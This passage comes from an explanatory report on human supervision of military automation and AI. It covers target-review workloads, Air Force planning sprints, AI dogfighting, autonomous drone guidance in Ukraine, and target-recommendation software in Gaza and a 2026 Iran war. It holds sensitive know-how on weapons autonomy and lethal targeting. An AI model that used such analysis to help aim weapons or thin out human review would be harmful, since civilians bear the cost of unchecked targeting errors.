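| Training | Too little preparation for civilian traffic in a combat zone | Too little preparation for supervising a complex automated system |
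| Command | Weakened the tracking team and left reports unchecked | Habitually used automatic settings and left a known fault unfixed |

The table also shows why neither case supports a simple rule about automation. More human involvement might have saved the aircraft over Iraq, but people were already deeply involved on the Vincennes, where a closer look at the machine's data might have saved the airliner.

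### Displays that show reasoning and doubt

The simplest display fix is to show each person the facts they need. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a setting to make the query range follow the selected aircraft. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the Aegis displays after the inquiry. These changes take the crew almost no time, because a commander who is already looking at the screen needs only a glance. They also address errors that actually happened, though nobody can test whether they would have prevented the event.

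Explaining an AI system's reasoning is harder. Puscas distinguishes an explanation after the fact, which helps people understand the system before they next use it, from a display that shows what the system is doing in real time. The real-time display is more useful in combat, but it gives the operator more to read. Puscas also warns that an interface can hide a system's complexity instead of reducing it. Puscas doesn't give effect sizes for these approaches or say how much time they take, so a buyer can't tell from the report how many errors a better explanation would prevent.

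Showing uncertainty could let reviewers spend more time on the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose the headquarters software marks 200 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful. The officers spend nine minutes on each of those and catch 80% of the errors among them. They spend one minute on each of the other 800 and catch 20% of the errors there.

| Method | Time | Wrong targets approved |
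|---|---|---|
| Careful review of everything | 150 hours | 20 |
| Quick look at everything | 17 hours | 80 |
| Useful doubt marks, covering 70 of the 100 errors | 43 hours | 38 |
| Useless doubt marks, covering 20 of the 100 errors | 43 hours | 68 |

Useful marks give the officers most of the benefit of careful review in less than a third of the time. This benefit depends on the software reporting low confidence in the cases where it is wrong. If it reports high confidence in those cases, the marks direct the officers' attention to the wrong ones.

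Horowitz and Kahn's experiment provides a small test of reliability information under time pressure. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the share of people who changed their answer by only about 1.7 percentage points. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result shows that a general label had little effect, but it does not show whether a good warning about a specific case would work. The drone operators whom Cummings and Mitchell tested were also under time pressure, and the software's advice distracted some of them.

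### Automation that adapts to workload

Under adaptive automation, a machine takes over more of the work when its operator is overloaded and gives it back when things are calm. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's bad effects to designers who fix the division of work in advance. An adaptive system could, in principle, let operators keep practising in quiet periods and get help in busy ones.

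The machine first has to detect that the operator is overloaded. Puscas describes air traffic control simulations that used eye movements to estimate mental workload, and calls the use of such data in military interfaces largely exploratory. In DARPA's swarm trial, the commanders' headsets made eye tracking impossible.

Each change may also leave the operator mistaken about who is doing what. Studies of automated cars that Puscas reviews found that the range between partial and high automation was particularly dangerous, with drivers crashing because they thought the car was handling more than it was. The crew of the USS John S. McCain made a similar mistake without adaptive automation.

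Which tasks the machine takes over also matters. On the Vincennes, the crew had to deal with the gunboats and the airliner in the same few minutes. An adaptive system could have helped by handling more of the gun battle so that the captain could study the aircraft. If it had judged the aircraft instead, it would have removed people from the decision that most needed them, and Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type anyway. Adaptive automation protects judgment only if its designers have decided beforehand which judgments to protect, and there is little evidence yet on how well it works in combat-like conditions.

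### Forced checks

A forced check stops the system from proceeding until someone takes a step such as confirming an altitude or recording a reason. After the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm important reports, especially ones that arrive just before firing. The crew would probably have had time for this, since the officer needed only to look at one number and, according to the inquiry, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. A Patriot crew with ten seconds would have time for one such check, but not for a discussion.

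The check has to use separate evidence, because agreement among people who have all heard the same claim is little better than one person's word. Three other people on the Vincennes supported the report of a descent, but the inquiry couldn't establish that they had reached that view independently.

Checks can also turn into habit, as they did for Bainbridge's operators, who wrote down readings without noticing them. Checking takes effort that people need for the job itself. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions and then had to check the computer too.

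Another kind of check is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this in seven or ten seconds, which shows that it is possible under time pressure for a simple task. But everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so reduces automation bias. Participants still switched answers in 23% of rounds. Since half the advice was wrong at random, it should have contradicted about half of the first answers, which means people switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

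Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would teach operators to distrust it, which is a risk of planting false targets to keep reviewers alert. Puscas reports a gentler suggestion from the UK defence ministry's doctrine centre that operators be asked to search for specific objects or anomalies. This gives them a real task but uses some of the attention the automation was meant to free.

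### Training on failures

Training can give operators the practice that automation takes away. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or providing a simulator if that was impractical. Half an hour in an eight-hour shift would take about 6% of a crew's time. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves on a basic simulator, but to learn fast, accurate reactions they need a realistic one, which costs more.

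Operators also need to see automation fail in the simulator and to learn which situations make failure likely. If it always works in training, crews learn to expect that it always will. Michael Brode, in a 2025 thesis that Air University summarises, wants crews to train both with and without automation so that they know when to override it and can carry on if it breaks. His advice is sensible, but it is an officer's argument, not an experimental finding.

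None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis exposed participants to an automation failure during training. The participants' poor recoveries might therefore overstate how badly a well-prepared crew would do.

Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Software that keeps learning makes it harder to prepare crews because, as Puscas points out, it may learn different things in the field than it did in training. A crew's understanding of it can then go out of date without anyone noticing. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", since a computer that compensates smoothly for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to fix.

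Bainbridge thought failures that unfold within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, however expensive, because displays and practice would not be enough. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

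## Do human-machine teams perform better than people or machines alone?

On average, a person working with AI does better than a person working without it, but usually worse than whichever of the two is better at the job alone. Many people defend human involvement in military decisions on the ground that the combination gets better results. That defence fails where the machine does better by itself, and the case for keeping people involved must then rest on something else, such as responsibility for the use of force.

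### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together on the same task. The teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), which is a medium to large gain. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small loss. Many studies compare the team only with people alone, so a team can look successful even when the AI would have done better without the person.

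The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the team outperformed both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They illustrate this with two tasks from a single study that used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for both.

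| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A second opinion helps only if someone can tell when to prefer it. Suppose the people and the AI made their mistakes independently, and the team was right whenever both were. Exactly one of them would be right about 48 of every 100 hotel reviews, and the team would have sided with the right one on about 29 of those. Always following the AI would have been right on 33. In the bird task, exactly one would be right in about 36 of every 100 cases, and the team would have sided with the right one in about 31.

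Results also varied by task. Teams lost 0.27 on decisions, where people choose from fixed options, and gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain rests on few measurements and could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work is easier to divide because a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned separate parts in advance.

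If the pattern holds in a military headquarters, AI should help officers more when they draft a plan with it than when they approve targets from its list. The findings also give less reason to expect that better displays would improve target approval, since neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average.

These experiments measured doctors, students and online workers, and none took place in combat. Results varied widely around the averages. Most scores also count every error equally, which an army shouldn't do. Suppose an AI alone gets 20 targets in 1,000 wrong, and two of those are hospitals. A team that gets 25 wrong but spares both hospitals would score worse even though its result is better.

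### Newer models

AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had processed 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because most experimenters still don't test the AI by itself. The shortfall is larger than the 2024 figure of 0.23, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks differ, so it doesn't prove that better AI makes teams perform worse.

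Teams did better by both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were also associated with a larger gain over people alone, unlike in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as leads for future experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. The automated method could also have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI agent from a different model family check more.

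The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many must have used models weaker than today's. As models improve, AI alone will do better than people at more tasks, and in those tasks giving a person the final decision has tended to reduce performance.

### Planning air operations with AI

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and a military coding team write tools during each experiment. Air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft during a battle, then use the tools in a simulated fight. The table combines figures from Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* and DVIDS's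 *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*.

| Sprint | Task | People without the tools | With the tools, or the tools alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and permitted | Used as the baseline | Teams decided seven times faster, and software produced three times as many valid answers |
| July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
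| September 2025 | Draft a course of action | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options workable | Under a minute, with 97% workable for the best tool |

The gains in speed are too large to dismiss. In April, the same battle managers worked through similar scenarios, first without the tools and then with them. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to account for a sevenfold increase in speed.

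Quality is less certain. In the first two sprints, the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the programme, told The War Zone that not all of July's options were workable. His example was software that picks an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

Faster tools also shift work from devising options to reviewing them. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, three times as long as the crews took to devise three options unaided. In practice, the officer would have to rely on the software to rank the solutions.

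September's figures, 97% against 48%, look like a rout. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

- The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under deliberate stress. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare.
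- People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, which people forgot under pressure and software did not.
- The company with the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.
- Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand. The Air Force compared the best software with typical human performance, a comparison that favours the software.

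The Air Force, which wants these tools, judged the plans itself and did not report hiding from the judges which plans came from software. It also gave percentages without saying how many plans they were based on. The result may still be right, but an outside panel scoring anonymous plans would have produced much stronger evidence.

The biggest design gap for judging teams is that the September figures give one score for people and one for software, but none for people who edit the software's plans. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described using the software this way, calling some of its output "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. If the software really produces workable plans twice as often as the staff do, the meta-analyses suggest that letting the staff overrule it would make the plans worse. But if the staff know about the weather and the software doesn't, their edits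 could help. The Air Force could test this by scoring the edited plans too.

In May 2026 it joined three of the planning functions in a larger experiment called MASH. One company's software identified possible actions, another's matched weapons to them and a third's drafted the plans (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Linking tools compounds their errors. If each is right 90% of the time and nobody catches a mistake along the way, the final plan is right only 73% of the time.

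The operators evaluated the software as experts, while the developers sat behind them and changed it in response. This is good human-centred design but a weak test, because the operators helped shape the software they were evaluating. One captain said his team finished five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends matched the previous sprints (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

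### From simulated dogfights to real ones

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, an AI agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated close air combat. The pilot never hit the AI's aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* attributes part of the AI's advantage to Air Force training rules that tell pilots not to pass within 500 feet of another aircraft, which the AI did not have to follow. The pilot followed the rules at first, then adapted, and survived longer in each round.

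The simulation also gave the AI information that no real aircraft would have. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules from the perspective of the Lockheed Martin team, whose agent came second and also beat a human pilot 5–0. Each agent received its opponent's position, speed, orientation and remaining "health" without sensor errors, and could adjust its controls 50 times a second. It did damage by keeping the opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. The damage rose from nothing at 3,000 feet to a maximum at 500 feet, so the scoring rewarded the close, aggressive flying that training rules restrain.

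In September 2023 DARPA and the Air Force had an AI agent fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in real dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within half a mile of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. A safety pilot sat in the X-62A but never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reported that officials refused to give the win-loss record, citing national security. The flights showed that AI can fly a fighter safely in a dogfight, but the public can't tell whether it flies one better than a person.

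DARPA (2023) had noticed differences between simulation and live flight in earlier tests of the X-62A. The U.S. Air Force counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Engineers could make those changes between test flights, but they would not be able to do so in the middle of a war.

Later tests have dealt with the problem of perfect information. In eight flights, the X-62A carried out 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real T-38 jet, using live data from an infrared sensor, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Lockheed, which supplied the AI agent, did not give the number of attempts.

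One of DARPA's aims for the dogfights was to learn whether pilots would trust AI to fly while they concentrated on the wider battle. It measured this trust with test pilots in L-29 training jets. Some pilots are reluctant to hand over the controls. The War Zone mentions a DARPA test in which a pilot, convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him, switched it off before it could help, so the team could perform no better than he would have alone.

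### Flying with uncrewed aircraft

The Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready "loyal wingmen" by 2032, officially called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The trials have progressed quickly:

- In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*.
- In December 2025 the US Navy flew two autonomous target drones under the direction of a virtual F/A-18. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes them defending patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft.
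- In February 2026 an F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20 to patrol, change its route and take on simulated threats, as AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) reports.
- In July 2026 a YFQ-44A, one of the aircraft the Air Force is developing for this role, fired a missile at a digital target. The U.S. Air Force said that people kept oversight of the weapon's release.
- In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A for the first time.

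In the October flight, the pilot acted as a "quarterback", giving broad orders that the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks (Airforce Technology, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

These demonstrations show that the equipment works, and the Air Force has good reason to do them first. But they involve one pilot and one or two drones, and their organisers announced no measure of how well the team fought. A proper comparison would fly the same mission against the same opponents with two crewed fighters, then one fighter and a drone, then drones alone. It would also record the pilot's workload, because a pilot busy with a tablet may fly worse.

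### What the trials leave out

Enemies try to mislead, but *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in an Australian Army journal, argues that most AI systems make decisions as though no one else were making any. Its example is a robot choosing a path to a hill. The shortest path doesn't depend on anyone else's choices, but the safest path does, because an adversary can make a path dangerous. A robot that assumes a road is empty by chance can drive into an ambush. The criticism applies less to the dogfighting agents, which fought opponents who manoeuvred against them. But those agents always knew where the opponent was, so a decoy could not have fooled them.

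War also produces situations that no briefing covers. The September sprint was unfamiliar to its human participants, but the briefing documents gave everyone each missile's chance of defeating a given target. When an enemy introduces a new jammer, that number is wrong, and the software has no better one. An experienced officer might suspect this after a few strange failures, but the trials don't show whether one would.

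The trials also mostly depend on radio links. FlightGlobal reports that the F-22 follows extremely strict limits on its radio emissions to stay hard to detect, which has made it difficult to communicate fully even with other crewed aircraft. A pilot can't direct a drone while keeping radio silence, and an enemy can jam the link if the pilot does transmit, so in either case the drone is left to operate alone.

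Of the things these tests leave out, goals will be the hardest to add. The dogfight simulation had a formula for damage. The DASH judges marked plans as workable or unworkable, but a workable plan to destroy a bridge can still be a mistake if the army needs the bridge next week. A later sprint changed the rules of engagement partway through. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund promises problems with trade-offs and "no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to what commanders do but will be harder to score, because experienced judges may disagree about the best plan.

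Because of these gaps, the machines' victories can't be generalised to all combat. But the gaps don't necessarily favour people. Enemies deceive human crews too, and the crew of the Vincennes misjudged an unfamiliar situation even though the data on their screens was accurate.

### Do teams reason differently from people?

Comparing the scores of people and human-machine teams assumes that both are attempting the same thing. Peter Layton doubts this in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*. He argues that a headquarters using AI thinks with a mixture of human and machine intelligence, and that the machine's contribution shifts decisions towards what it can count.

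Layton contrasts manoeuvre, which aims to surprise and paralyse enemy commanders until their will collapses, with positional warfare, which aims to destroy soldiers and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them. Software can model losses and replacements much more easily than a general's state of mind, so Layton expects human-machine teams to drift unintentionally towards attrition. If both sides use such software, the front may stagnate.

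Layton's main examples are Ukraine, where fighting became more static in 2023 as the army's Delta software spread, and Israel's use of target-recommending software in Gaza. He calls the link between Delta and the static fighting "conceivable, but unprovable", which is fair because minefields, artillery and drones can stop an offensive with or without planning software. Armies also pursued numerical targets long before AI, as American commanders did when they counted enemy dead in Vietnam.

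His claim that machines can't grasp manoeuvre is too strong. A designer could include an enemy's likely confusion in a model, at least roughly, and the Australian article recommends that machines estimate an opponent's intent and morale. His argument about incentives holds up better. Developers improve whatever the judges score, so a tool tuned on the number of workable strikes will get better at proposing strikes. A staff could counter this by writing down what it wants to achieve before opening the software, and by asking for at least one plan that doesn't depend on destroying anything.

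### Is a machine a teammate?

Officers who run these trials often call the software a "teammate". The word has a serious basis in research. In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and four co-authors listed ten challenges that a machine would have to meet to be a good team player. In plain terms, it must:

1. accept a commitment to the joint work, and warn the others if it can't keep it;
2. model what the others intend and are doing;
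3. be predictable to them;
4. take direction;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
6. notice and interpret the others' signals;
7. negotiate over goals when the situation changes;
8. treat plans as something to revise together;
9. help direct the others' attention without swamping them;
10. help keep down the effort that coordination costs.

The October flight demonstrated the fourth item on the list by Klein and his co-authors. To meet the seventh, a drone whose patrol route had come within range of a new missile battery would have to tell the pilot and propose another route. To meet the ninth, it would have to wait if the pilot was busy evading a missile. Klein and his co-authors wrote the list to show how much machines still had to improve, so it is odd to apply their terms to any software that returns an answer.

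In a 2021 report for the Air Force, the US National Academies accepted teaming as a useful model for designing AI because it draws attention to communication, coordination and shared awareness. The report kept people in authority over the AI and did not treat it as an equal. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* proposes a larger role for machines, which would progress from closely supervised tools to teammates that form their own view of a situation and choose their own actions. Some would coordinate other members of the team, although command would stay with people.

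Ben Shneiderman, who argued that high automation and high human control can coexist, rejects the metaphor of the machine as a teammate. He prefers to think of AI as a powerful tool, because a machine isn't legally or morally responsible for what it does. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass objected in 2007 that robots lack the human qualities teammates rely on in one another, and that designers would do better to exploit the differences between people and robots than to make robots imitate colleagues. The findings on divided work give these objections some support.

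The two sides are often talking about different moments. When engineers are designing a drone, they can create a better display by asking what a good wingman would tell the pilot. After the drone has shot down the wrong aircraft, saying "the team made a mistake" hides the roles of the pilot who gave the order, the commander who approved the rules and the company that wrote the software. Investigators can question all of those people and a court can punish them, which is impossible with a drone.

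## Where has combat pushed automation past what people can supervise?

In trials of human-machine teams, people mostly have a working radio link and time to read a plan, but in war they often lack one or both. Ships have to stop missiles that arrive faster than a crew can judge them, and jamming cuts drones off from their pilots. In both cases, forces have mostly had people make the decision earlier, although a few newer drones may leave the choice of target to software. In planned air strikes, people still approve the targets, but software can propose them faster than anyone can check them carefully.

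### Guns that fire by themselves

Navies have carried automatic guns for last-moment defence since about 1980. The best known is the American Phalanx, which combines a radar with a rapid-firing gun and can detect, track and shoot at a missile without an operator's command. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the gun is effective out to 1,500 metres, the gun has five seconds to stop it. A sailor who needed ten seconds to approve the shot would be too late.

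The crew therefore decides beforehand. Officers set the conditions under which the system may fire, and change them as the threat or the traffic changes. In general terms, they can limit:

- the directions and distances the system covers, for example by leaving out the lane that friendly helicopters use;
- the speed, height and course an object must have before it counts as a threat;
- the identification signals that rule an object out;
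- the periods when automatic mode is on, and who may switch it off.

Such bounds suit the sea because few harmless things fly fast and straight at a warship. The gun's short range also limits the damage from mistakes, but doesn't prevent them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff because it fitted the gun's rules, which took no account of the ship behind it. Several rounds hit the Missouri.

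Many supervised automatic defences work over land, where the airspace is more crowded. Rules based on speed and course separate missiles from friendly aircraft less reliably there, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

A large attack doesn't always require an automatic mode. Russia sends hundreds of drones against Ukraine in a night, along with missiles and guided bombs. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study by the French institute Ifri, describes how Ukraine moved from scarce, expensive missiles to a layered defence with sensors, mobile gun teams and cheap interceptor drones. Software combines the sensor data and alerts the crews. Most of the Russian drones are much slower than missiles, which leaves people time to act. Ukraine kept many of the decisions with people, although this requires a lot of personnel.

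### Drones that lose their link

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching its video, usually to crash it and its explosives into a target. Jamming can break the connection before the drone arrives. Terminal guidance software counters this by steering the drone to a target that the pilot marked while the link still worked. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian companies developing such software as an add-on for many kinds of drone.

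The pilot still decides what to attack, but slightly earlier. Because the pilot has picked a particular vehicle, the drone is semi-autonomous in the American sense, like a homing missile. But the pilot loses the chance to call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. Operators can't override the guidance once jamming has cut the link, which is when the guidance matters most. This contradicts a CSIS finding, reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions at any time.

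AI-guided drones were rare in 2024. Ukraine put nearly two million drones on contract that year, and about 10,000 of them, or roughly half of one per cent, definitely used AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher behind the count, cautioned that the real total might be much higher. According to the military news site Trench Art, large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, but there is no comparable public count of how many had AI guidance.

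The strongest claim about performance also comes from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of soldiers and manufacturers and reported that guidance raises an FPV drone's hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, a unit with 30 drones would hit about 22 targets instead of four or five. Commanders under attack would be reluctant to give that up. But the figures come from people who use or sell the equipment, and nobody compared guided and unguided drones on matched targets. Crews may save the guided drones for targets that are easy to see.

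Reports from the front differ on how well AI targeting works. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, citing Reuters, reports that a pilot with the call sign Mex credited the guidance with a hit on what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. Bohdan, a soldier whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly on vehicles crossing uneven ground. CSIS, by contrast, describes a widely used system that can follow fast-moving targets.

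Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. His figure and the higher CSIS hit rates can both be right, because steering towards a tank that a pilot has already marked is much easier than finding one under a net.

Some drones may now find their own targets as well. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that Russian and Ukrainian drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. But a year later George Barros, the institute's director of innovation, told France 24 that the Hornet, a drone Ukrainian units use against Russian convoys, can select its own target in Russian-held territory, even without a connection. The interview appears in Modern Ghana's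 *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. France 24 also examined 13 strike videos and placed nine of them more than 80 kilometres beyond the front line.

The videos can show where a drone hit, but not whether a person or the software picked the lorry. If Barros is right, people choose the area and the kind of target and leave the choice of individual vehicle to the machine, as users of the Harpy do. The Harpy, however, looks for enemy radar signals, which few civilians emit. A military lorry can look much like a civilian one, so the same arrangement puts civilians at greater risk on a road.

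### Target lists in Gaza

Target-planning software puts pressure on the people supervising it through the number of targets it recommends. Israel has for years used Gospel and Lavender to combine intelligence and recommend targets, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Gospel mainly recommends buildings, and Lavender recommends people.

Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to his April 2024 article in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Early in the war, officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was male, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

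The Israeli military disputed this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and military orders.

Outsiders can't easily test either account. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and the military's reply describes what analysts must do but not how long they spent doing it. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules required a full examination and hurried officers skipped it.

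Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, while nine minutes each would take 5,550. But the reported check was limited less by its length than by its content, because officers confirmed only that the target was male. They could catch a woman whom the software had marked in place of a man, but not a man it had wrongly marked as a militant, however long they spent. On this account, the officers still formally made the decision but had stopped examining whether each man was a militant. Whether such an approval still counts as human control is disputed.

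### Maven in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute.

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon, was at the centre of the planning. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Reports disagree about the role of Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Air Force Times describes it ranking targets and drafting legal justifications for strikes. In *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, New York Times reporters Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues write that Claude helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers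 but doesn't directly create targets.

US forces also used Grok, a rival model from xAI, in the Iran war. Gungor (2026) reports in *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a sworn court statement that Maven let US forces send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley also credited Grok with greater efficiency. He made the statement to help keep xAI's data centre running during an environmental lawsuit, so he had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance.

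People are supposed to be involved at several stages of this process. In the sequence Defense One (2026) describes, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. Specialists match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into a war plan and then into orders for units. Maven shortens at least some of these stages. In a video quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days.

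The speed has benefits. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations, said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which helps crews avoid Iranian threats. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US officials also value Maven's speed in picking new targets because it gives Iran no pause to rebuild.

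It is less clear that people could judge what they were approving. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that operators had very little time to review targets and that "mistakes will be made". In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures predate the war, and the software has probably improved since. Such software can also be overconfident. In a 2021 Air Force experiment, a targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence.

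*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined an earlier campaign in Somalia. It found no evidence that early use of Maven there reduced civilian harm, which increased. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time, but it weakens any assumption that better data processing protects civilians by itself.

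With enough staff, a military could check a thousand targets in a day. At nine minutes each, the review would take 150 hours, which about 19 officers could complete in one eight-hour shift. Even at an hour each, it would take 125 officers, and staff could do most of the work on fixed buildings before a war. Barnes and colleagues report that the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with American commands. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the workforce of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90%, and the regional command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one, according to a report relayed by Air Force Times.

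### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2016 a barrier separated it from the base. Satellite images showed a sports field and blue and pink walls, and the school had its own website.

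In March, people briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry told Barnes and colleagues that the United States was responsible. Officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against newer images, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had. Officials considered new technology an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error.

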